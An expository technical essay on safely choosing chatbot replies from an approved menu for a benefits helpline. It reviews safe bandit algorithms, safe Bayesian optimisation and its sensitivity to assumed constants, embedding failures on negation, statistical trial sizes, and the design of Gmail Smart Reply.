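In a simulation with two features, the baseline's reward was 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, which allowed a random share of 22.4%. Over 250 runs, every choice stayed above the floor. The conservative algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues fell below it early, as its cumulative constraint permits, but had lower regret at first. The test was easy because the baseline already achieved 93% of the best arm's reward of 2.4.

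Khezeli and Bitar state their guarantee for each round separately, so the designer has to choose the risk levels carefully. A 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds would allow an average of 100 violations. In their simulation, they made the permitted risk inversely proportional to the square of the round number, which kept the total risk below 10% for a run of any length.

Moradipari and colleagues reduced the number of baseline rounds from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\log T$. They also let the baseline action vary between rounds, as it would if the helpline's default depended on the message.

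### The safe option and the safety gap

Pacchiano and colleagues write in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that knowing a safe action is "absolutely necessary". The constraint applies from the first round, when the learner has no data, so the learner must be told in advance of at least one safe action. On the helpline, this is the default reply, which has an expected harm of 0.02.

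The safety gap determines how far the learner can move away from that reply. Picture a straight line in feature space from the default to the best permitted option. The learner can go along it until the worst plausible harm reaches the limit. If $m$ is the uncertainty about the best option's harm, the fraction of the way it can go is at least

$$\frac{\tau-c_0}{(\tau-c_0)+m},$$

where $c_0$ is the default's harm. With $m=0.09$, a gap of 0.03 allows the learner to go a quarter of the way, and a gap of 0.01 only a tenth.

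A learner stuck near the default might never find out how good the distant options are. The algorithm compensates by widening its confidence intervals for reward by a factor of

$$1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0},$$

where $r_0$ is the default's helpfulness. This makes it optimistic enough to keep exploring in the right direction, but the regret bound, which is otherwise of order $d\sqrt T$, grows by the same factor. If the default's helpfulness is 0.5, the factor is 34 at a gap of 0.03 and 101 at a gap of 0.01.

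Part of this regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some set of weights makes regret at least the larger of $d\sqrt T/(8e^2)$ and $(1-r_0)/\bigl(21(\tau-c_0)^2\bigr)$, once $T$ is large enough. The table gives this bound for a helpline with two features and a million messages.

| Harm limit | Safety gap | Factor in the upper bound | Least worst-case regret |
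|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 101 | 238 |
| 0.025 | 0.005 | 201 | 952 |

The constraint adds nothing to the lower bound in the first row, because ordinary learning already loses 34 points, but it multiplies the bound by 28 in the last row. A strict harm limit therefore adds little to the loss only if the default reply is much safer than the limit requires.

If nobody knows the default's harm or helpfulness, the algorithm can first send only the default until it has estimated both. The regret from this phase grows with one over the square of the gap. This approach also assumes that the default meets the limit, since the helpline sends it to everyone during this phase.

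### Replies do not blend

These guarantees rely on intermediate options. A doctor can give half a dose, but there is no reply halfway between "call this number" and "send the late report". Pacchiano and colleagues require every point on the line between the safe action and any other option to also be available. They note that the per-round problem has no solution for unrelated arms, because sending the default gives no information about the other 20 replies, and trying one of them even once might break the limit.

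One option is to relax the constraint so that it limits the average harm over a random choice of reply. Suppose an untested reply could have an expected harm of 1. The helpline may then send it with probability $p$ as long as $0.02(1-p)+p\le 0.05$, so it can reach about 3% of users. Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret bounds for unrelated arms under this rule. But the average doesn't protect the users who receive the untested reply, so this version loses most of the appeal of a per-round limit.

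The other way is to use mild replies to learn the harm of stronger ones, as in the two-feature example. The finite-list version of Safe-LUCB requires at least one option from the safe starting set in every round, and during the starting phase those options have to vary in every direction of the feature space. The people writing the menu would therefore need to include harmless replies that test each feature. This is easy with two features, but with 768 features that describe only the reply, 20 mild replies can reveal the weights in at most 20 directions, and the selector has to allow for the worst-case weights in the rest.

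### Limiting the harm that occurs

*Safety by Design*, by Dragazis and Pacchiano, limits the harm that occurs in each round, not its expected value. Its learner chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and a known function $g$ of the dose scales both the expected harm and the random variation around it. A dose $a$ is acceptable if

$$g(a)\Bigl(c(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr)\le\tau,$$

where $c(x)$ is the expected harm of a full dose in context $x$ and $\kappa$ measures the size of the noise. If $\kappa=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the noise term is 0.30. With an expected harm of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05, the scale $g(a)$ can be at most 0.155.

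The regret is still of order $d\sqrt T$. In experiments, the method broke the limit much less often than methods that constrain only expected harm. An earlier workshop version of *Safety by Design* cited leaks of private information from language models as one motivation.

A chatbot can't send 15% of a reply, so each reply would have to meet the condition at full dose. If we know only that harm lies between 0 and 1, the standard value of $\kappa$ is 0.5. The noise term alone is then 1.5, more than the maximum harm of 1, so no reply would pass, not even the default. The helpline would need evidence that a reply's harm varies little between users, which is hard to get for rare disasters.

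*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests several guardrails, including one that averages the probability of harm over the possible explanations of the data, weighted by how probable each explanation is, and rejects an action if the average exceeds a cutoff. The test was a bandit with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. This guardrail will usually allow options sooner than one based on the worst plausible case, but it depends on the initial probabilities being reasonable.

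### What the features of a reply would be

The designers of a helpline could choose features by hand, such as whether a reply mentions a deadline, gives an instruction or names a sum of money. These are easy to inspect, but they leave a lot out. The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. *Safety by Design* allows embeddings as contexts, and its main theorem then assumes that expected harm is a weighted sum of these numbers. The theorem's conclusions depend on this assumption, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

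A linear score adds up each feature's contribution, regardless of the other features. In the two-feature example, suppose that instructions and deadlines are much more dangerous together than apart, because a user who follows a wrong instruction about a deadline loses her benefits. Suppose this adds $0.5$ times the product of the two features to the true harm. The two mild replies each score zero on one feature, so their harm doesn't change and the helpline collects the same data as before. After sending each one 2,500 times, it admits the late-report reply at an estimated harm of 0.04, but that reply's true harm is now 0.29, nearly six times the limit. More data on the mild replies would not correct this estimate, only narrow the uncertainty around it.

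Adding the product as a third feature would fix this case, but the designer has to know to include it. A large embedding may already capture many such combinations, which is the best argument for using one. Even so, a score that is accurate on average isn't enough, because the selector picks the most helpful reply that the score allows. If definite, specific replies tend to be both more helpful and more dangerous, the selector will favour replies whose harm the score underestimates.

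An agency could check this by having people rate the harm in several thousand message-reply pairs. It would fit the weights on half of the pairs and look for the largest underestimates of harm in the other half. That would catch common errors, but probably not a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

Pacchiano and colleagues extend their results to non-linear formulas, as do Dragazis and Pacchiano, but the designer still has to choose a family of functions that contains the true function. Other methods assume only that similar options cause similar harm.

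Large embeddings also need a lot of data, and recent work tries to reduce the amount by pooling data across tasks or learners. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) studies many related tasks whose weights all depend on the same few underlying factors. For example, if 58 county helplines used 768 features and shared five factors, estimating each county's weights separately would take about 44,500 observations in total, ignoring constants and noise, while the pooled method would need about 3,900 in each phase of learning. In this setting, every choice must also earn at least a fixed fraction of a baseline's reward. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of learners uses a shared estimate to work out which actions meet a similar floor.

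On simulated data and film ratings, Lin and Moothedath's algorithm satisfied its constraint and outperformed the alternatives. However, the simulated rewards had almost no noise, with a variance of one in a million, and user feedback on a helpline would be far noisier. The proofs assume that features follow a bell curve, which Lin and Moothedath call restrictive after the first phase. In the first phase, the algorithm also blends the baseline with random vectors, which is again impossible with written replies.

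### Is a refusal harmless?

A chatbot's natural starting point is its default reply or a refusal, such as "I can't help with that". Bandit papers tend to assume that the starting point is safe. Liaw and Plaut, for example, score every abstention as zero. In *Safety by Design*, a dose of zero causes no harm by definition, so the algorithm doesn't need to be given a safe action.

Now suppose someone texts the helpline at two in the morning to say her father has chest pains and ask whether his benefits cover an ambulance. The right reply tells her to call an ambulance immediately. If the helpline refuses to answer, or gives the caseworkers' opening hours, she may lose time checking his benefits when she should be calling for help.

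The average can hide such cases. Suppose refusing has an expected harm of 0.5 in an emergency and 0.01 otherwise, and one message in 1,000 is an emergency. The average harm is then about 0.0105. An agency that measured the average harm of refusing on past messages would conclude that it was well within a limit of 0.05, even though the expected harm in an emergency is ten times that limit. The model of Pacchiano and colleagues cannot represent this difference, because its safe action has the same expected harm in every round.

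Moradipari and colleagues let the baseline change from round to round, which suits the helpline better. The helpline could send the emergency number whenever a message mentions chest pain, and the ordinary default otherwise. But their basic method assumes that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward in each round, and their extension to unknown rewards still requires a baseline that performs acceptably every time. The chest-pain rule doesn't meet that requirement, because it would miss a message like "Dad's gone grey and sweaty."

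The answer also depends on what the agency compares a refusal with. Compared with no reply, a refusal does almost no harm, and the emergency counts only as lost helpfulness, which the constraint doesn't limit. The helpline could then refuse everyone and still satisfy the theorem. But refusing may be the most harmful thing it can do if the comparison is with the best reply available. The mathematics works with either definition, so the agency has to choose one before it picks a limit.

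When the learner abstains, it also doesn't find out what would have happened if it had answered. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero, and they conclude that the learner should always abstain. That advice assumes that abstaining is safe. If both answering and abstaining could be catastrophic, the learner has no safe option to start from, and it needs a person to take over or someone who already knows the right reply.

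## Safe Bayesian optimisation: when the safety model is wrong

A linear harm model fails if harm isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes that harm changes gradually between similar options, rather than following a particular formula, so an option close enough to a known safe one must also be safe. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or money to test, such as a robot's controller. It keeps a statistical estimate of how every setting would perform and uses it to choose the next test.

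*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe version of Bayesian optimisation. One application was electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt must test only options whose expected score is above a threshold. Like the safe linear bandits, it needs a known safe option to start from.

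### One expansion step

Suppose a clinic wants to find the best dose of a drug between 0 and 100 mg. Each dose has a safety score from 0 to 1, and the clinic must not test any dose that scores below 0.5. It knows that 20 mg is safe. After several measurements at 20 mg, the confidence interval for that dose's score has a lower end of 0.8. The clinic also assumes that the score never changes by more than 0.025 per mg. This maximum slope is called a Lipschitz constant.

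SafeOpt certifies a new dose $x'$ if some dose $x$ that it has already certified satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the interval at $x$, $L$ is the maximum slope, $d$ is the distance between the doses and $h$ is the threshold. The score at 20 mg can fall by 0.3 before it reaches the threshold, which takes at least $0.3/0.025=12$ mg. SafeOpt therefore certifies every dose from 8 to 32 mg, although the clinic has tried only one of them.

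Now suppose the true score is 0.85 up to 30 mg and then falls by 0.025 per mg, reaching 0.5 at 44 mg. If the clinic tests 32 mg next and gets a lower end of 0.75, it can go another 10 mg, to 42 mg. Further tests bring it closer to 44 mg but never past it.

If the clinic had assumed a maximum slope of 0.01, it would have used the same measurements at 20 mg to certify every dose up to 50 mg, where the true score is 0.35.

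| Assumed maximum slope | Doses certified from 20 mg | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (too large) | 17 to 23 mg | Safe, but slow |
| 0.025 (correct) | 8 to 32 mg | Safe |
| 0.01 (too small) | 0 to 50 mg | Doses above 44 mg are unsafe |

The measurements at 20 mg were accurate, so the clinic can't detect the error from them. It may also encounter the error immediately, because SafeOpt picks the option it is least certain about among those that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the most uncertain options usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. Here that boundary is 50 mg.

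Sui and colleagues prove that, if the constants are right, then with high probability SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and eventually gets close to the best option it can safely reach, which may not be the best safe option overall. If doses from 70 to 80 mg were safe again and worked better, SafeOpt would never test them, because it cannot cross the unsafe doses in between.

### How practical versions set the constants

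SafeOpt also depends on the width of its confidence intervals. It models the scores as a Gaussian process, which gives each option an estimate and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is larger for options unlike those already tested. The interval extends $\beta\sigma$ on either side of the estimate. The guarantee requires a $\beta$ calculated partly from an upper bound on the true function's norm. The norm is larger for functions with bigger and more rapid changes.

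In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4. The quadrotor version used 2 and also dropped the slope constant. The proof does not hold with these shortcuts, so Fiedler and colleagues tested whether the shortcuts also cause unsafe choices. They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. In the table, final performance is the score of the option the algorithm judged best, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the true maximum.

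| Version | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (the proposed repair) | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

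On the worst function, the rule of thumb led to unsafe choices in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the norm set too small, the algorithm made unsafe choices on the worst function in 1,338 runs, although the designer had allowed a 1% risk, or at most about 100 runs. The average over functions looks acceptable by that standard, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and a designer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is the worst one.

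Choosing a very large norm as a precaution doesn't work either, because the algorithm may then never start. Even with the correct norm, three runs in ten never started, and with double that norm, about seven in ten didn't. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a usable bound on the norm from what engineers normally know. They conclude that SafeOpt and related algorithms are "cautious" in practice but don't ensure hard safety limits.

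### Proposed repairs

The paper's fix, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. It certifies an option using only the last measurement, a known limit on measurement error and a known maximum slope. If the clinic measures 0.85 at 20 mg and the error is at most 0.05, the true score is at least 0.8 and the certified interval is again 8 to 32 mg. The Gaussian process only chooses among certified options, so a bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. LoSBO never makes an unsafe choice if the error limit and maximum slope are correct.

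LoSBO did best in the experiments, but it had information that a real user would lack. The experimenters found the maximum slope by evaluating each function on a fine grid, then added 10%. With an assumed slope of 0.01, LoSBO would certify 50 mg just as SafeOpt does. Estimating the slope during the search doesn't solve the problem, because the tests needed for the estimate would also have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting the slope from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer may have these for a motor, but nobody has a comparable simulation of what benefits claimants do after reading a text message.

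The limit on measurement error is a problem for a helpline too. If harm is scored as 1 when a reply harms a user and 0 when it doesn't, a single outcome for a reply with an expected harm of 0.02 can differ from that expectation by 0.98. With an error allowance that large, no reply would ever pass a harm limit of 0.05.

Other researchers have kept the norm and tried to estimate it. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate random functions that fit the data so far and use their norms to set a high estimate for the true function's norm. The designer no longer has to guess the norm, but the safety proof assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of measurement error but still takes the norm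 as an input. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) estimates uncertainty differently, but its guarantee also depends on modelling assumptions and a starting set of safe options.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) has a more modest aim. Its algorithm allows violations up to a chosen rate and otherwise falls back on the standard of care, much as the helpline falls back on its default reply. In its experiments, violations stayed below that rate.

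These proposals have not yet changed common practice much. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most applications still set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3 and that finding an upper bound on the slope is "not trivial". It also cites an application that had safety violations because its Gaussian process had the wrong settings.

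### Is harm smooth over text?

To use SafeOpt on replies, the helpline would need a measure of distance between texts. The usual choice is to compute an embedding of each text and take one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

Adding "not" to a reply, or a zero to a dose, can make the reply harmful while barely changing its text, and embeddings often place the two versions close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Over a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged almost equivalent, the models placed the original closer to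 its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases.

Embedding models also distinguish numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentences were about finance, so the result doesn't directly measure errors in doses.

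Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed safety check that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and was meant to flag any with a similarity below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, yet the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should". The samples were small and came from one system, but the lowest similarity among the 56 edits was 0.83, well above the threshold.

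Suppose that reversing the instruction in the 0.96 pair raises expected harm from 0.02 to 0.5. The two texts are 0.04 apart, so SafeOpt's maximum slope must be at least $0.48/0.04=12$. With the helpline's safety gap of 0.03, SafeOpt could certify only texts within $0.03/12=0.0025$ of the default, or those with a similarity above 0.9975. The paraphrase in Cao's example scored between 0.82 and 0.95, so SafeOpt would reject harmless rewordings too.

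A slope of 0.6 would be just low enough for SafeOpt to admit a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.95. But SafeOpt would then also calculate that the reversed instruction's harm is at most $0.02+0.6\times0.04=0.044$, and would certify it even though its actual harm is ten times the permitted level.

An approved menu makes the problem worse because its replies cover different topics, so they are much further apart than paraphrases would be. With a safe slope, the helpline would probably send its default reply forever. A finite menu always has a slope that is large enough, which can be found by dividing the difference in harm between each pair of replies by the distance between them and taking the largest result. But to calculate it, the designers would already need to know how harmful every reply is.

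Better embeddings would help. Frias points out that ordinary tests exaggerate the weakness, because people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. When he matched the pairs for shared wording, the two best models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal roughly 80% to 90% of the time. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) presents an embedding for radiology reports trained to detect changed findings. It rated a negated report as less similar to the original than one with harmless synonyms 99.1% of the time. But it rated a report that swapped left and right as less similar than a real paraphrase in under 10% of cases.

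Asking a language model to judge similarity doesn't avoid the problem either. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) found that even its best model tended to overrate the similarity of reports that differed by a single negation.

Sui and colleagues' test on film recommendations is encouraging because films, like replies, are separate items with nothing in between. They described 1,682 films by 20 features learned from users' past ratings, and SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film that the user rated below the threshold. Two films were close if the same people tended to like them, so the distance reflected the outcome that the algorithm had to predict. A helpline could do something similar if it had many records of which replies had harmed which users. But the distance measure would then in effect be a learned harm score, with the same errors.

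A maximum slope has to hold for every pair, so an embedding that is right for 99% of pairs doesn't supply one. The same is true for incoming messages. "I sent my report" and "I never sent my report" look alike, but a reply that is safe for one sender may lead the other to lose her benefits.

SafeOpt is better suited to the helpline's numerical settings, such as how many days before a deadline to send a reminder. Harm probably changes little between ten days and nine. It jumps once the deadline has passed, but the designers know this in advance and can exclude reminders after the deadline.

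### Testing each reply separately

Without smoothness, the helpline has to establish the safety of each reply on its own evidence. If a reply harms a fraction $p$ of the users who receive it, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that $n$ users in a row come to no harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which for large $n$ is close to a simple fraction:

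$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. To show that a reply harms fewer than 1 user in 10,000, the helpline needs about 30,000 uses with no harmful outcomes. At 100 messages a day, that takes 300 days even if every user gets the same reply.

This result covers only the kind of context in which the helpline tested the reply. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to age and gender subgroups, each with its own sample size. With 20 replies and ten kinds of context, the helpline has 200 combinations and needs six million clean uses, or 164 years of messages. If the selector may send each reply in only two kinds of context, the total falls to 1.2 million, or 33 years. A national service with 100,000 messages a day could reach that total in 12 days if messages were spread evenly,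 but testing each reply in a kind of context that accounts for 1 message in 1,000 would still take 300 days.

A good reply can fail the test. One that harms 1 user in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 uses without harm. If one use causes harm, the helpline needs about 47,000 uses in total to establish the same bound. These trials also involve real claimants, so a reply that harms 1 user in 1,000 will probably hurt someone before the helpline withdraws it.

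A record with no reported harms is weak evidence of safety if most harms would go undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless, because the result depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed patients. If the helpline hears about one harm in ten, 30,000 uses with no reported harm show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Restoring the bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 300,000 such uses.

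Some users will also lose their benefits for reasons unrelated to the reply. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller already on the market, planned for 1,250 patients over up to two years. Finding no liver problems among them would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they included comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug. A helpline would have to compare its users with similar claimants who got a different reply or none.

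### What expert review adds

A caseworker who reads "you do not need to report a change of income" can see that it is wrong, so the helpline doesn't have to wait for someone to lose her benefits to discover the error. Reviewers are good at finding errors that harm everyone who follows a reply, and they notice the "not" that an embedding may miss. They can also list the situations in which a correct reply becomes dangerous, so that the designers can stop the selector from sending it in those situations.

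Review can reduce the number of trials needed, but only to the extent that the reviewers' confidence is justified. In a simple Bayesian model, a reviewer who is 95% sure that a reply harms fewer than 1 user in 1,000 is claiming to know as much as 3,000 uses without harm would show. The helpline would still need 27,000 more harmless uses to be equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who claims to be that sure from reading the reply alone is claiming to know as much as all 30,000 uses would show.

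A reviewer can't tell from reading a reply how often the selector will send it to the wrong person, how many users will misunderstand it, or what they will do next. A second reviewer with the same training may well overlook the same things. Finding out how often approved replies cause harm requires following up with the people who received them.

An agency could do this for the menu as a whole. If it followed 30,000 users across all replies and found no harm, it could put the average harm rate below 1 in 10,000 after 300 days. But that average covers only the messages that arrived, and a situation that comes up once in 30,000 messages has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

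## Gmail Smart Reply: selecting from an approved set of replies

Smart Reply, a Gmail feature, reads an incoming email and offers the user three short replies, such as "Sure, I'll be there." Google launched it in November 2015 in Inbox by Gmail, a separate email app. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) explains how the first version worked. The neural network could have composed any sentence, but Google made it choose from a prepared set, as the helpline's selector does. Google's set was far larger than the helpline's 21 replies, and the user decided whether to send a suggested reply.

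### From an email to three suggestions

A small neural network called the trigger first determines whether Smart Reply suggests anything. Google trained it to predict whether the user would answer the email from a phone, based on the words of the email and facts such as whether the sender is in the user's address book. It was meant to screen out newsletters, which need no reply, and open-ended questions and sensitive topics, which need more than a short reply. But the training labels recorded only whether people had replied, and people also reply to sensitive emails, such as news of a death. The trigger let through about 11% of messages. For the rest, Smart Reply showed nothing and left users to write any reply themselves, a harmless fallback that the helpline doesn't have.

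Google built the set of replies in advance:

1. It collected the most frequent sentences from anonymised emails, which gave a few million distinct sentences.
2. Software stripped each sentence to its core, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as the same message.
3. Engineers defined 100 clusters of meaning, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", with three to five examples each. An algorithm spread these labels to sentences that shared words and phrases with the examples. By repeatedly sampling sentences that were still unlabelled, it also found up to five times as many new clusters.
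4. Human raters looked at the highest-scoring sentences in each cluster and judged whether each one belonged there.

The raters judged meaning. Kannan and colleagues don't describe anyone checking whether a sentence was polite or safe to send, so this approval is weaker than a caseworker's review of a helpline reply.

Smart Reply used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network, to choose from the set. The LSTM scored a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the email and the tokens before it. Scoring a million replies of ten tokens each would take ten million steps per email.

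Google avoided this by storing the set as a prefix tree, or trie, in which replies that begin with the same words share a branch. Suppose the set contains only "I can do Tuesday", "I can do Wednesday" and "I can't make it". After "I can do", the tree allows only "Tuesday" or "Wednesday". Beam search moves through the tree one token at a time, keeping only the $b$ most probable beginnings after each token. With $b=16$ and ten-token replies, it takes about 160 steps, however many replies the set contains.

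Beam search can miss a good reply that begins with an improbable word, because it drops that word early. Kannan and colleagues found that its top reply matched the one from scoring the whole set 93% of the time at a beam size of 16 and 99% at 128. A mismatch adds to selection loss but cannot produce an unlisted reply. These figures measure agreement with the reply the network scores highest, which may be a poor one.

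The highest-scoring replies tend to be near-copies. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the first four were "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there", "I'll be there" and "Yes, I can". Smart Reply lowers the scores of replies that would suit almost any email, then allows only one reply per cluster. If the top two include a clear yes and none of the top three is a no, it searches the negative replies separately and puts the best one in third place. For the meeting email, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". When Google turned the diversity step off, the click rate fell by about 7.5%.

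Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from phones. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, reported about 12% a year later. These are shares of replies sent, while the trigger's 11% is a share of messages received, so comparing them doesn't show that users accepted nearly every suggestion.

### Why banning words was not enough

Google could have let the network write its own replies from a restricted vocabulary. Kannan and colleagues thought this might deal with profanity and spelling mistakes, but not with the many ways to offend in ordinary words. Their examples of unsuitable replies include "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". To block "Leave me alone" by restricting the vocabulary, Google would have to ban "leave", "me" or "alone", and could also lose harmless replies such as "Let me check" or "I'll leave at five".

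Banning specific phrases would be more precise than using a fixed set of replies, but somebody would have to think of each phrase first. A fixed set excludes even an insult that nobody anticipated, unless it gets through the selection process. Word bans do work when the word itself is the problem. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) mention in *I Can't Reply with That* that Gmail suppressed suggestions containing gendered pronouns because of concerns about wrong guesses.

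### How slowly coverage grows

Kannan and colleagues sampled 10 million short replies, of at most about ten tokens, and found that more than 40% occurred only once. A reply drawn at random from the sample therefore has a better than 40% chance of matching none of the others, and a newly written reply has almost the same chance of matching nothing in the sample. By this reasoning, known as the Good–Turing estimate, even a menu of every distinct reply in the sample, more than four million of them, would lack the exact wording of over 40% of new short replies.

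Google could not have included those one-off replies in the approved set anyway because, to protect privacy, engineers could inspect only statistics on anonymised sentences that many users had written.

To see how coverage depends on menu size, we need an assumption about how common each reply is. A frequent pattern in language is Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If there are $K$ possible replies, a menu of the $m$ most common ones then covers a share of about

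$$\frac{\ln m+0.58}{\ln K+0.58}.$$

For 40% of a 10-million sample to occur only once, $K$ must be about 9 billion.

| Replies on the menu | Share of new short replies covered word for word |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 51% |
| 1 million | 61% |
| 10 million | 71% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of approved replies adds about ten percentage points. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per reply, going from 10,000 to 100,000 replies takes 750 hours, and going from 100,000 to a million takes 7,500. The real distribution may differ somewhat from Zipf's law, but the Good–Turing estimate doesn't depend on it.

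Word-for-word matching is too strict a test, since "Thanks!" can usually replace "Thank you!" On an average day, Smart Reply generated 12,900 different suggestions in only 376 clusters, and users chose 4,115 of those suggestions. Kannan and colleagues conclude that a system with five or ten canned replies would fall far short. But like any log of selected replies, these counts don't show how often users wanted something else.

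The table also leaves out long replies. In an early Google study, only about a quarter of replies had 20 tokens or fewer. A menu that covered 60% of those short replies would therefore cover at most about 15% of all replies.

*EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024), an outside audit, gives a rough idea of the gap in practice. In May 2022, the researchers used public emails from the energy company Enron to recreate the inboxes of 150 employees in Gmail, and recorded what Smart Reply suggested. It offered nothing for 63.6% of the emails that the employees had answered. When it did offer something, the suggestions averaged 3.17 words, compared with 10.12 for the first sentence of the employee's reply. Some of the 63.6% may be emails that the trigger rejected even though the set had a good reply. The emails were also about 20 years old and came from one company.

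The helpline would probably need fewer replies than Gmail, because its users ask about one subject. But much of the variety in its replies comes from people's circumstances, so a claimant whose report is three months late cannot use the reply for someone two weeks late. In email, much of the variety is in the wording, and a user loses little by sending "Thanks!" instead of "Thank you so much!"

### A listed reply in the wrong conversation

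The tree guarantees that every suggestion is in the set, but whether it suits the email depends on the network. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). The phrase is very common in email, so the network defaulted to it when uncertain. Google adjusted the scores to allow for how common each reply is in general. A Google product announcement with the same main title also credits feedback from staff, who had been getting the suggestion at work. The phrase still belonged in the set because it is the right reply to some emails, and Kannan and colleagues list it among the clusters that engineers defined by hand.

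Robertson and colleagues studied such mismatches by first interviewing 15 employees of a technology company. One described the system suggesting "that's great news" as a reply to an email about a death. The researchers then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies, each meant to illustrate a type of problem. About 84% of the replies were suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, some slightly edited. In one pair, the sender writes that a doctor found them in good health, and the reply is "That's too bad."

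The researchers varied who had sent each email and collected 9,504 ratings from 259 people. Raters would have sent 39.6% of the replies unchanged to a parent and 35.6% to a supervisor. They edited the reply in 70.2% of cases, and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. Because the researchers chose the pairs of emails and replies to be problematic, these figures don't measure how often real suggestions are unsuitable, but the gap between parents and supervisors shows that the recipient affects whether a reply is suitable.

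Sometimes all three suggestions are wrong. One Enron employee answered an email with "I do not want my name in the article." For the same email, Smart Reply suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." Of all the suggestions in the comparison, 81.2% were positive, even though Google had designed the diversity step to add negative ones.

### The person who taps Send

Each of those three replies would have gone out only if the employee chose it. Tapping a suggestion opens a draft that the user can edit, and a second tap sends it. Some of the people Robertson and colleagues interviewed wrongly thought the first tap would send the email at once.

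This check can reduce harm a great deal. Suppose one suggestion in 20 would cause offence and users spot 99% of those before sending. The offensive share then falls to one in 2,000. If software sent its top suggestion automatically, the share would stay at one in 20. (These figures are invented.)

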